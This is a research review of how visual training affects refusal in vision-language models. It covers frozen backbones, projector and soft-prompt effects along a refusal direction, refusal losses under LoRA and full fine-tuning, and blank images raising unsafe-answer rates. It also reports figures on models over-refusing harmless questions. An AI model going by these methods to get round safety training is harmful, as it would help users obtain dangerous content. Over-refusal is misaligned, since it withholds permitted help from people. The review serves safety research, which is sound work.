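The reasoning result from Lee and colleagues is the clearest demonstration. They tested four frozen Qwen3 models, each with a projector of about 50 million parameters trained on the conversations with empty reasoning sections. They switched reasoning on in the prompt and counted the answers that contained reasoning.

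| Frozen language model | Answers with reasoning, MMMU-Pro | Answers with reasoning, BLINK (single-image tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 19% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% | 80% |

With the smallest model, the visual tokens overrode an explicit written switch in about four out of five answers on MMMU-Pro. The larger models followed the switch more often, though not consistently.

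Lee and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to the projector alone, using 16,384 math problems that the model could read only from an image. Half the reward was for a correct answer, a quarter for the right format and a quarter for reasoning at all, and an answer without reasoning earned nothing. This restored reasoning at every model size. With the same frozen weights, the model either reasoned or answered without reasoning, depending on how the projector was trained.

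Lee and colleagues warn that behavior trained into a projector works like an instruction in the prompt. A stronger prompt can override it, so any guarantee that depends on it is weak. If this is true of refusal, a firm system prompt might counteract a projector that encourages compliance. But a user's prompt might also counteract a projector trained to trigger refusals, so a builder could not rely on that training.

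Applying this to refusal is an inference, since Lee and colleagues measured only reasoning. Every training conversation had an empty reasoning section, whereas ordinary image data rarely shows a model answering a harmful request. For refusal to weaken, the effect of training on harmless answers would have to carry over to harmful requests.

### Soft prompts and refusal

Research on text-only models makes that carry-over plausible. Refusal depends partly on a direction in a model's internal vector space. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) estimates this direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Removing it from the model's internal vectors reduces refusal of harmful requests, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Anything in the input that shifts those vectors along this direction could also change whether the model refuses.

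A few learned vectors in the input can produce such a shift and so control refusal in either direction. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* describes a method that trains a soft prompt to move requests along the refusal direction or against it. The researchers used it to make models safer, and it improved their resistance to jailbreaks.

Changing refusal was the aim of that study, but Taraghi and colleagues looked at unintended changes. They adapted four chat models with about 20,800 harmless conversations each, using four methods. Two methods, Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, learn vectors for the input and leave the model's weights fixed. The other two were LoRA and IA³, which learns vectors that rescale values inside the model.

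The soft prompts tended to lower safety scores, while LoRA and IA³ tended to preserve or slightly raise them. IA³ did significantly better than both soft-prompt methods, and LoRA did better than P-Tuning. Across all methods, safety fell by an average of 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and the results varied a lot between models. Llama 3's scores hardly changed under any method, whereas P-Tuning caused large drops in Mistral's.

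These soft prompts were the same for every request and contained no images, so they are an imperfect stand-in for a projector. Still, they are evidence that freezing the weights is not enough to guarantee refusal.

### What a learned prefix can and cannot do

Petrov and colleagues worked out mathematically what a learned prefix can change in a frozen transformer. Take one attention layer and a prefix of one vector. If the layer's output at some text position was t, the output with the prefix is

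t′ = (1 − s) · t + s · v

Here s is the share of attention that the position gives to the prefix, and v is a vector that depends only on the prefix and the frozen weights. The prefix scales down the original output and shifts it in a fixed direction.

A prefix cannot change the relative attention that a layer gives to the words in the text. Suppose that, without a prefix, a position divides its attention among three words as 60%, 30% and 10%. If a prefix takes half of the attention, the words receive 30%, 15% and 5%, so the first word still gets twice as much as the second. Full fine-tuning can change these proportions.

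Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on tiny transformers. One had learned to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a learned prefix got 0%. Another had learned four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two) and chose among them at random. A prefix could make it perform any one of the four with at least 90% accuracy. In a larger model, a prefix could also combine two known skills, sorting and then adding one, with 93% accuracy, but it could not teach the model to count how often each digit occurred.

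A prefix can therefore bring out skills that a model already has, but it is very hard to teach the model new ones this way. This limit doesn't protect refusal, because a chat model learns to continue text and follow instructions before it learns to refuse, and refusal training doesn't erase those abilities. Making the model comply with a harmful request is like selecting one of the four tasks, not like teaching it to sort backwards. Petrov and colleagues similarly take the success of jailbreak prompts as a sign that current safety training hides undesirable skills without removing them.

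Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible view from probability theory in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a prompt as evidence that updates a model's expectations about which task it faces. A prompt can make an expected task more likely, but no prompt can make the model perform some tasks unless its weights change. A chat model has seen both refusals and helpful answers in training, so a prompt can elicit either.

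### How far the theory applies to visual tokens

Visual tokens are weaker than the prefixes in this theory in one respect and stronger in another. Full prefix-tuning inserts learned vectors at every layer, while a projector supplies them only at the input. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that performance dropped significantly when the learned vectors were inserted only at the input.

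On the other hand, there are many more visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5 puts 576 of them beside a question that may have only 20 tokens. If a text position spread its attention evenly over all 596, the image would receive 97% of it, and the original output would count for 3%. Real attention is far from even, but *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that a model's attention departs further from its original pattern as the prefix gets longer. The researchers present this as a challenge to Petrov and colleagues. The two results are compatible if the changes arise in later layers, because a prefix that alters one layer's output also alters what the next layer attends to.

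The mathematical limits are also less strict than they first appear. A second paper by Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proves that even a single attention head can approximate any continuous function with the right prefix. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that one attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a very wide class of functions, given a suitable soft prompt. But these proofs construct the vectors by hand, and sometimes require very many or very large ones. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) notes that the proof for prefixes shows such vectors exist, not that training would find them. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that some transformer can approximate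 any function in a broad class with the right prompt, but also that there are datasets a given single layer can't memorize with a prompt of any length.

In practice, the limits probably protect against a different danger, which is that a projector trained on image data could teach a frozen model harmful skills it never had. If they do, the worst answers the projector can draw out are roughly those the chat model could already have written. Petrov and colleagues also expect learned prefixes to leave existing skills intact, including the ability to refuse. But their experiments used small models and simple tasks, and they leave open how far the limits apply to large language models.

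## How much refusal of written requests is lost when the language model is trained?

A frozen backbone answers a text-only request exactly as the original chat model does, provided the prompt format stays the same. Freezing therefore preserves whatever refusal the model would lose if visual training changed its weights. Researchers can measure that loss without building a frozen system, by comparing how often the original chat model and a version whose weights changed during visual training refuse the same written requests.

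In 2024, three research groups compared open models such as Vicuna and Llama 2 before and after visual training. All three found that the visually trained models gave more unsafe answers. The increase ranged from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points, depending on the model, the wording of the requests and the judge.

### The same text, before and after visual training

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, compared LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna, the chat model it starts from, by giving both the same text without an image. They tested two sizes of LLaVA, each in a fully fine-tuned and a LoRA version. They also compared Llama 2's chat model with MiniGPT-v2, a successor to MiniGPT-4 in which that chat model is trained with LoRA.

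The requests were the AdvBench commands and XSTest's 200 harmful and 250 harmless questions. An answer counted as unsafe if it contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals.

| Language model | Unsafe answers, AdvBench | Unsafe answers, XSTest | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.3% | 9.5% | 26.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 6.5% | 26.5% | 8.8% |
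| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LoRA | 10.6% | 31.0% | 12.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.4% | 5.5% | 24.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, full fine-tuning | 2.1% | 10.0% | 14.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, LoRA | 4.4% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 31.6% |
| MiniGPT-v2, LoRA | 19.0% | 16.5% | 11.2% |

The Vicuna rows also give the scores LLaVA would have had with a frozen backbone. Full fine-tuning raised the smaller model's unsafe answers on XSTest from 19 to 53. The larger model started out safer and had a smaller increase, from 11 to 20. On AdvBench, MiniGPT-v2 changed the most, complying with almost a fifth of the commands, whereas Llama 2's chat model had refused them all.

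MiniGPT-v2's result may not be entirely due to its weights. Zong and colleagues used each model's default system prompt where it had one, so the two models may not have had the same system prompt.

When the researchers added a simple jailbreak to the AdvBench commands, Vicuna-7B gave unsafe answers to 69.4% of them and the fully fine-tuned LLaVA to 78.3%. Freezing the language model would have preserved relatively little refusal here, because Vicuna-7B was already so easy to jailbreak. Vicuna-13B was harder to jailbreak, and its rate of unsafe answers rose more with fine-tuning, from 49.8% to 74.2%.

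Keyword matching can count a useless answer as unsafe, so Zong and colleagues scored the answers again with Llama-Guard, a safety classifier. On the harmful XSTest questions, it classified 1.5% of answers as unsafe for Vicuna-7B, 11.0% after full fine-tuning and 15.0% after LoRA. These rates were lower than with keyword matching, but in the same order. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the rate was 1.0% both before and after full fine-tuning, and 6.0% after LoRA. Llama-Guard can also miss unsafe answers, and it passed a fake product review that a LLaVA model had written on request. The loss of refusal in the smaller model therefore seems robust, while the loss in the larger, fully fine-tuned model depends on the scoring method.

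### Why LoRA did worse

In LLaVA, LoRA preserved less refusal than full fine-tuning at both model sizes, with the same training data. This might be unexpected, because LoRA confines the change in the backbone to a low rank.

Zong and colleagues attribute the loss of refusal to a few harmful examples in the training data. Much of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data comes from language models, including conversations from ShareGPT. Llama-Guard flagged 247 examples, about one in 2,700, as unsafe. These included explicit sexual material, insults aimed at religions and jailbreak prompts. The researchers argue that LoRA learns more effectively than full fine-tuning from a small number of examples, and so absorbed more from the harmful ones.

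They tested the idea by removing the flagged examples and retraining the LLaVA models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the unsafe-answer rate on XSTest was then 22.5% with full fine-tuning and 21.5% with LoRA, a difference of two questions. LoRA no longer did worse than full fine-tuning, as expected if the explanation is right.

The larger model's results fit this pattern less well. On XSTest, LoRA was worse by 4.5 percentage points before the cleaning and by 4.0 points after it (10.5% against 6.5%). On AdvBench, LoRA was worse before the cleaning and slightly better after it. The XSTest differences amount to eight or nine questions, and Zong and colleagues report only one trained model for each setting, so chance could account for some of these differences.

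The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, is another possible cause. When Zong and colleagues later gave LLaVA-1.5 extra safety training, they set the learning rate 20 times as high for LoRA as for full fine-tuning. If the original LLaVA versions differed in a similar way, the comparison mixed the effect of the learning rate with that of the number of trained weights.

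Harmful examples explain only part of the loss. Full fine-tuning raised Vicuna-7B's unsafe-answer rate on XSTest by 17 points, and 13 of those points remained after the cleaning. LoRA raised it by 21.5 points, and 12 remained.

### Training on filtered data

Llama-Guard could have missed harmful examples, so the remaining loss of refusal might still come from bad data. In their 2024 work on visual training and refusal, a second group, Lee and colleagues, filtered more strictly and started from a chat model with stronger refusal training. This is a different group from the one that connected a projector to GLM-5.2.

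They removed examples from LLaVA's two training stages if Llama-Guard 3 flagged the question or answer as unsafe, or if an image classifier flagged the image as explicit. They then trained Llama-2-Chat 7B with both stages of the LLaVA-1.5 recipe, which took about six hours on four GPUs. They also used Llama-Guard 3 to judge the model's answers.

| Text-only test | Llama-2-Chat 7B | After visual training |
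|---|---|---|
| SorryBench, unsafe answers | 6.5% | 26.2% |
| WildJailbreak, unsafe answers | 10.9% | 58.1% |
| Average of the two | 10.4% | 54.4% |
| XSTest, harmless questions refused | 68.0% | 19.6% |

The rate of unsafe answers rose as training went on. Because the filter had removed the harmful material it could find, Lee and colleagues concluded that the visual training itself weakens refusal.

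Judging by the figures, the average of the two tests gives nearly nine tenths of the weight to WildJailbreak, whose requests are deceptively worded. SorryBench is the better guide for requests that state plainly what the user wants. Its unsafe-answer rate quadrupled, but to about a quarter of the requests, not to more than half.

The paper also gives two different averages for the same fully fine-tuned model, 54.4% in the main results and 58.6% in a later table that compares ways of freezing some of the layers. The increase is 44 points by the first average and 48 by the second. The model's safety figures in the later table are almost identical to those for a model built on Vicuna (58.7%), so the researchers may have copied them from the wrong experiment.

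When training started from Vicuna-7B, the average rose from 11.6% to 58.7%. The scores after training are identical to those the paper gives for the public release of LLaVA-1.5. If the two are the same model, nobody had filtered its training data, so the Llama 2 experiment is better evidence about the effect of training on harmless data.

### Answers labelled by hand

Automated judges make mistakes in both directions, as the LLaVA results show. For *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) instead read and labelled 1,800 answers themselves.

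The study compared three pairs of models: LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna-13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat 7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat 7B. Its 40 questions came from earlier work on jailbreaking and covered eight prohibited subjects, such as fraud and invasion of privacy. Each model received every question once unchanged and four times with different jailbreaks. The vision-language models received the whole set twice, first with a related photograph and then with a blank white picture.

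The labels were refusal, neutral, harmful and not applicable. Agreement on the 100 answers that more than one person labelled was 0.674 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. People evidently also find it difficult to decide whether an answer is harmful.

In all three pairs, the vision-language model gave harmful answers more often than the chat model. LLaVA's rate was 6 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on the plain questions and 27.5 points higher on the jailbreaks. The 6-point difference amounts to only two or three of the 40 plain questions, so it is less reliable than the jailbreak result, which is based on 160 requests.

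These differences do not isolate the effect of changed weights, because the vision-language models, unlike the chat models, always received an image. Pantazopoulos and colleagues used the blank picture to imitate a text-only request, but it still adds visual tokens. The image also affected the answers, since with jailbreaks the blank picture led to more harmful answers than the related photograph. The researchers note that they did not try removing the image completely.

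Qwen-Chat and Qwen-VL-Chat may also not be a true before-and-after pair. Zong and colleagues list Qwen-VL-Chat's backbone as Qwen, without the "Chat" that they include for Llama 2. If Qwen-VL-Chat was not built from Qwen-Chat, it had no refusal training from that model to lose.

### How harmless data can weaken refusal

Visual instruction data contains almost no refusals, so training on it favors helpful answers to any request. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, call this a compliance bias and argue that it obscures a model's refusal training without erasing it. As evidence, they report that LLaVA-1.5 became much safer after brief training to refuse some harmless questions. Harmless questions could hardly have taught it which requests are dangerous, so it may have kept that knowledge from its earlier training. It may instead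 have begun to refuse more requests of every kind.

The XSTest results from Zong and colleagues support the idea of a general shift toward compliance. Vicuna-7B refused 90.5% of the harmful questions and 26.0% of the harmless ones, a difference of 64.5 points. After full fine-tuning, it refused 73.5% and 8.8%, a difference of 64.7 points. The model had become more willing to answer both kinds of question but distinguished between them about as well as before. In the larger model, the difference grew from 69.7 to 75.2 points. LoRA is a partial exception, because it narrowed the difference to 57 points in the smaller model.

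To locate the change inside the network, Lee and colleagues gave harmful questions to Llama-2-Chat and to its visually trained version, then compared the vectors that each layer produced at the last position. In the first layers, the cosine similarity between the two models' vectors was close to 1, so the models were doing nearly the same thing. It fell to about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 and to about 0.2 in the deepest layers. Other researchers had identified layers 6 to 14 as important for recognizing and declining malicious requests. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest that visual training weakens refusal by disturbing these "safety layers".

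The analysis is suggestive at best. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so small changes accumulate with depth even if no layer is special. If every layer kept 95% of the similarity that reached it, the similarity would be about 0.49 after 14 layers and 0.19 after all 32. These values are near the measured ones, although the measured curve stays close to 1 for longer. The safety layers were also not the ones that differed most.

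The comparison also lacks a control. Lee and colleagues used only harmful questions, so the similarity might fall just as much on harmless ones, such as questions about cooking. A model that is about to comply will have different internal vectors from one that is about to refuse, so the difference could be a result of the lost refusal rather than its cause. Freezing layers 6 to 14 during training reduced the loss of refusal, which is better evidence that those layers are important. Lee and colleagues call for further investigation.

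In a more detailed search, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that refusal can depend heavily on very few parts of a network. Their paper, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, examines individual values, which they call neurons, inside ten vision-language models. They replaced a neuron's value with its average on harmless requests and measured whether the model became less likely to begin a refusal. For comparison, they did the same with 300 neurons outside their list of candidates. Because other neurons can take over when one is disabled, they repeated the search up to three times.

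Li and colleagues found between 48 and 130 such neurons per model, fewer than 0.01% of the total. Disabling all of them at once lowered refusal of harmful text by 9 to 33 percentage points. If refusal depends this heavily on so few neurons, ordinary training could plausibly damage it while barely affecting general language ability. But they did not compare the finished models with the chat models these were built from, so the experiment doesn't show that visual training alters these neurons.

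### The benefit of refusing less

Some of the lost refusal was over-refusal. Full fine-tuning cut Vicuna-7B's refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 26.0% to 8.8%, and Wang and colleagues measured a similar 8.0% for the finished LLaVA-1.5. A frozen backbone would have kept refusing about a quarter of these questions.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on who uses the system. Suppose 1,000 requests all sound as sensitive as those in XSTest, but only 20 are harmful. At the measured rates, Vicuna-7B would refuse about 255 harmless requests and answer 2 harmful ones, while LLaVA-1.5 would refuse about 86 harmless requests and answer 5 harmful ones. For a photo-editing assistant, avoiding 169 unnecessary refusals might justify answering three more harmful requests. For a system that can explain laboratory procedures, even one of those three answers could do more harm than the avoided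 refusals do good.

XSTest also favors this argument more than the other tests do, because its harmless questions are meant to provoke unnecessary refusals. The AdvBench commands are openly harmful, so MiniGPT-v2's rise from 0% to 19% on them can't be a correction of excessive caution.

The largest reported drop in over-refusal is the least certain. Lee and colleagues found that Llama-2-Chat 7B refused 68.0% of the harmless XSTest questions, more than twice the 31.6% that Zong and colleagues found for the same model. Different system prompts might explain this gap. Lee and colleagues also found that LLaVA-1.5 refused 25.3%, barely less than the 27.3% for Vicuna, the language model it was built on, whereas Zong and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both put LLaVA-1.5 below 10%. The way Lee and colleagues counted refusals may explain part of the disagreement, since they describe it as a keyword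 search in one place and as a check by GPT-4 in another. Zong and colleagues' results are therefore a safer guide to how much over-refusal falls.

### Do newer models lose as much?

More recent work mostly tests finished vision-language models without also testing the chat models they were built from. The results show how well newer systems refuse, but not how much refusal they lost during visual training.

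Li and colleagues gave their ten models, which include members of the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4 families, 472 harmful requests without an image. The models refused between 79.2% and 99.6% of them, according to GPT-4o. Developers had built six of the ten by attaching a vision encoder to an existing language model, as in LLaVA, and those six refused between 85.6% and 97.8%. The ten models refused only 0.9% to 6.1% of harmless requests, but these were everyday instructions, not harmless requests that sound harmful, like those in XSTest.

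A vision-language model with a trained backbone can therefore refuse written requests reliably. The developers may have mixed refusals into the visual training or added safety training afterwards, or their recipes may simply do less damage. The data don't include the original chat models, so they can't show which explanation is right. The heavy losses reported in 2024 came from LLaVA-style recipes that included hardly any refusals, and recipes that include more may not cause such losses.

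In *Think in Safety*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several finished vision-language models before and after further training to reason at length before answering. In one experiment they replaced every image with a written caption, so that the input was entirely text. The table gives the unsafe-answer rates on MM-SafetyBench and on JailBreaKV, a collection of jailbreak attempts.

| Model before and after reasoning training | MM-SafetyBench with captions | JailBreaKV with captions |
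|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, R1-Onevision | 48.2% → 65.0% | 6.8% → 23.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, MM-Eureka | 48.6% → 50.2% | 9.6% → 10.7% |
| Kimi-VL, Kimi-VL-Thinking | 57.6% → 55.7% | 19.3% → 29.6% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, LLaVA-CoT | 58.5% → 60.1% | 44.3% → 40.4% |

R1-Onevision lost a lot of refusal on both tests, whereas MM-Eureka lost almost none. Results for the other two pairs were mixed. Further training of a vision-language model does not necessarily reduce refusal, but some training methods clearly do. On MM-SafetyBench, the models already gave unsafe answers to about half the requests before the extra training, so there was less refusal to lose.

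Losses on particular subjects can also be much more severe than the average. *SafeMLRM* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL gave unsafe answers to fewer than 3% of requests about illegal activities, but R1-Onevision, which is built from it, did so for more than 50%. Across all the subjects and models tested, the relative increase in the rate of unsafe answers ranged from 8.1% to 2,500%.

### Narrow fine-tuning after release

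Users often fine-tune a finished model for one task, with far less data than the original visual training. Gulati and Raval (2026) studied an extreme case in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*. They used LoRA to train Gemma3-4B, a small vision-language model that had already been through safety training, on 1,500 questions about photographs of faces, paired with racist answers. They then tested it on ordinary prompts unrelated to faces or race.

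A judge model scored how severely misaligned each answer was, from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each prompt. Before the training, the model scored 1.4 on prompts with an image. After training with a LoRA rank of 8, it averaged 39.1 on those prompts but only 1.2 on text-only prompts, so a developer who tested only text would have missed the misalignment. With a rank of 128, it averaged 70.7 on prompts with an image and 41.2 on text-only prompts.

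The damage is related to the loss of refusal but differs from it. The test prompts were harmless, so the scores measure how far the model volunteered harmful content, not how often it complied with harmful requests. The training data was also harmful by design, whereas Llama-2-Chat lost much of its refusal after training on filtered data. Gulati and Raval later trained the damaged model on a narrow set of harmless examples, which lowered its image score from 70.7 to 40.8. They did not train the original Gemma on such data, so their results do not show whether doing so would weaken it.

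In LLaVA, LoRA harmed refusal more than full fine-tuning did. In the Gemma experiment, however, the smallest LoRA update left the text-only score almost unchanged, even after training on only harmful examples, and the damage grew with the rank. LoRA's effect on safety seems to depend on its settings and the training data.

Gulati and Raval also report that mixing in 10% harmful data was enough to cause serious damage. Their image score for that mixture is 39.12, with a margin of 1.51, and both numbers exactly match those of the rank-8 model trained entirely on harmful data. One of the two results may be a copying error, which makes the 10% claim uncertain.

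Freezing the backbone during visual training offers no protection once a user fine-tunes the language weights.

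## Does a model with intact language weights still refuse when an image is attached?

In most published tests, a model with intact language weights refuses less often when an image is attached. The frozen backbone keeps everything it learned about refusing, but a request with an image may not trigger a refusal. It is hard to say how much of the drop in refusals comes from the image itself, because researchers have rarely tested whether frozen chat models refuse requests that include images.

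### The same request with and without an image

The simplest way to isolate the effect of an image is to change only the input to a finished model. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), a different group from LLaVA's developers, did this in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. They tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V, which has the same architecture but more detailed captions in its training data. Their test set, VLSafe, pairs harmful written requests with harmless photographs. They gave each model every request in five forms and used Llama 3.1 to judge the answers.

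| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B, unsafe answers | LLaVA-1.5-13B, unsafe answers | ShareGPT4V, unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request with its photograph | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% |
| Request with the photograph obscured by noise | 57.2% | 32.9% | 55.3% |
| Request with a blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| Request with a written caption of the photograph | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Request alone | 1.9% | 0.7% | 4.1% |

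Attaching a blank image raised the smaller LLaVA's rate from 1.9% to 56.9%, even though a blank image contains nothing that could make a harmful request seem harmless. A caption conveying much of the photograph's content raised it only to 5.5%. The loss of refusal therefore depended mostly on the presence of visual tokens rather than on what the picture showed.

The effect was smaller with other requests. The smaller LLaVA gave unsafe answers to 12.7% of 330 written jailbreak prompts without an image and 21.5% with a related photograph. *VLM-GUARD* (2025) reports that a blank image raised the same model's rate of unsafe answers from 15% to 34% on 100 plainly harmful instructions. With jailbreak wording, the rate was already 42% without an image and rose only to 46% with the blank image.

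These experiments kept LLaVA's weights fixed while changing the input, but its backbone had already been fully fine-tuned, mostly on images paired with helpful answers. The language model may have learned to comply whenever visual tokens are present. A frozen language model can't learn that, although its projector might have a similar effect. The LLaVA results may therefore overstate how much an image weakens refusal in a frozen backbone.

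### Results for frozen backbones

MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and Llama 3.2 Vision are the main tested systems whose frozen language models had some earlier refusal training. The systems' developers reported that the language weights were frozen, but the safety studies don't mention it. Meta wrote in its release announcement for Llama 3.2 Vision that adapter training did not update the language model's parameters.

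Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, retrained MiniGPT-4 with its official code and gave it 750 harmful written requests from the HADES collection, each with a related photograph from a web search. The model gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of them. Vicuna-7B, the chat model the study used for comparison, gave unsafe answers to 26.1% of the requests when they came without images. This suggests that the image roughly doubled the rate, but the comparison is approximate because the two systems may have used different versions of Vicuna.

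LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA gave unsafe answers to 68.3% of the same requests with photographs attached. MiniGPT-4 did somewhat better, but it also differs from LLaVA in its projector, training data and ability to follow instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that freezing caused the difference.

InstructBLIP did worse than LLaVA on VLGuard, a test by Zong and colleagues. VLGuard pairs 558 harmless images with harmful written instructions, and 442 harmful images with one instruction each.

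| Model | Harmful instructions answered, harmless image | Instructions answered, harmful image |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 96.4% | 98.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 87.5% | 72.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, full fine-tuning | 80.7% | 55.9% |

The frozen systems hardly refused anything, but Zong and colleagues counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer. InstructBLIP learned from captioning and question-answering datasets, where answers are often only a few words long. A reply like that to a harmful instruction would count as unsafe even if it was useless. InstructBLIP's replies to harmless instructions were also poor. In comparisons judged by GPT-4V, the smaller InstructBLIP's answer beat a GPT-4V answer only 9.9% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the smaller LLaVA. InstructBLIP and LLaVA also use different versions of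 Vicuna.

Llama 3.2 Vision is a more informative case because Meta had deliberately trained its backbone to refuse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, tested the 11-billion-parameter model on harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench. It refused 76.2% of the text-only versions and 49.3% of the versions with an image attached.

A model that misunderstands a picture may fail to refuse but still give no harmful help, so Zhang and colleagues checked the answers. When Llama 3.2 Vision did not refuse, 95% of its answers at least partly addressed the harmful request, according to GPT-5.4-mini. Two judge models also agreed that at least 97% of the harmful pairs had the same intent in both versions.

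However, the text version states the harmful request in words, while the other version puts part of it in the picture. The 27-point drop therefore reflects both adding an image and moving harmful content out of the text. Indirect wording may matter a lot, since Llama 3.2 Vision also gave unsafe answers to more than half of the MM-SafetyBench requests when Lou and colleagues replaced the images with captions.

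Refusals can also become less common over a conversation. *REVEAL* (2025) reports that Llama 3.2 Vision refused 13.0% of single requests with images and gave harmful answers to 7.0%. In conversations with several turns, it refused only 1.7% and gave harmful answers to 16.6%, a higher share than any other model in the comparison. The text-only control covered only GPT-4o, so the study can't show how much the images contributed to Llama's results.

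### The missing comparison

A limited literature search found no study that trained the same chat model twice on the same image data, once with its weights frozen and once without, and then gave both versions the same harmful requests with images. Researchers would need that comparison to measure how freezing affects refusal when an image is attached.

Lee and colleagues, who trained Llama-2-Chat with the LLaVA recipe in 2024, came closest to testing this. They measured refusal every 400 training steps. The recipe's first stage changes only the projector, so a test at the end of that stage would measure refusal with the language weights intact. But they do not say whether their training curve starts with this first-stage model, and they list no score for it on requests with images in their results tables. The fully trained model gave unsafe answers to 96% of harmful requests with images.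 Without a score for the first-stage model, there is no way to tell how much of that came from changing the language weights.

First-stage models are rarely tested because they don't yet answer instructions properly. They have learned only to produce captions, so they may describe a picture when the user asks for something else. A judge looking for harmful content would count such a description as safe, while keyword matching would count it as unsafe because it contains no refusal phrase. We would learn little about refusal from either result. For this reason, Yang and colleagues tested safety only after instruction training.

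Training only the projector on instruction data would allow a fairer test, but the answers may still be poor. MiniGPT-4 didn't give meaningful responses on MM-SafetyBench or on FigStep, which presents harmful instructions as text inside an image, so Yang and colleagues left it out of those two benchmarks. They suggest that missing training data may have caused the poor responses.

### The modality-gap explanation

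A blank image weakens refusal, and Liu and colleagues argue that the cause is the modality gap between image and text inputs. In their account, visual tokens shift the model's internal vectors away from the region where its refusal training works.

They looked for such a shift by comparing the last layer's vectors at the end of the input. Inputs with images formed a separate cluster from text-only inputs, even when the image was blank. *VLM-GUARD* describes a related pattern in LLaVA, whose internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests were largely separate without an image but overlapped much more with a blank one.

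This explanation does not require any change to the language weights, so it could also apply to a frozen backbone. Liu and colleagues express it as

h = h* + α(h_blank − h_text)

Here h is the internal vector for a request with an image, h_blank is the vector for the same request with a blank image, and h_text is the vector for the request alone. The ideal vector h* would include the useful information from the image without the harmful shift. The number α, between 0 and 1, says how strong the shift is. Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

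h* = h + α(h_text − h_blank)

This simple example uses only how far each vector points in the direction associated with refusal, and assumes that the model refuses when this value is above 2. The numbers below are invented, with α set to 1.

| Request | Text alone | With a blank image | With the actual image | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful words, harmless picture | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
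| Harmless words, harmless picture | 0.5 | −1.3 | −1.5 | 0.3 |
| Harmless words, harmful picture | 0.5 | −1.3 | −0.6 | 1.2 |

The blank image lowers every value by 1.8, which is enough to make the model answer the harmful words instead of refusing. The correction adds 1.8 back, which restores the refusal without making the model refuse the harmless request. The correction doesn't help when only the picture is harmful, because the text alone wouldn't trigger a refusal and the picture adds too little to the value to change that.

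Liu and colleagues applied the correction to the vectors in every layer while the model was running. (One of the paper's later formulas has a minus sign where the correction needs a plus, presumably by mistake.) With a separate correction for each request, the smaller LLaVA's unsafe-answer rate on VLSafe fell from 61.5% to 3.2%. Its score on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, fell from 68.0 to 66.1. Because the method doesn't change the weights, a developer could use it with a frozen backbone, but would have to run the model on extra versions of each request.

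Other groups found smaller benefits. Han, Seol and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Birds, One Projection* that the correction lowered the unsafe-answer rate from 38.9% to 25.0% on one benchmark and from 39.1% to 32.3% on HADES. Yang and colleagues found that it lowered LLaVA's average rate over seven tests from 50.4% to 45.2%, but raised the rate on FigStep from 59.0% to 62.8%. FigStep puts the harmful words in the picture, so the correction has little text-based refusal to restore.

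Han and colleagues also found that a blank image shifted the model's vectors in similar directions for harmful requests and for ordinary visual questions. When they strengthened this shift, the model gave more unsafe answers and did worse on visual tasks, in some cases answering "No" to every yes-or-no question. Random shifts of the same size did much less damage.

They then removed the part of each vector that pointed along the shift, so they did not need to estimate α. This lowered the unsafe-answer rate on the first benchmark to 5.1% and raised a visual ability score from 41.9 to 44.0. If their result holds more widely, some of the damage to refusal and to visual ability has the same cause, and builders could reduce both together.

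### Does a smaller gap make a model safer?

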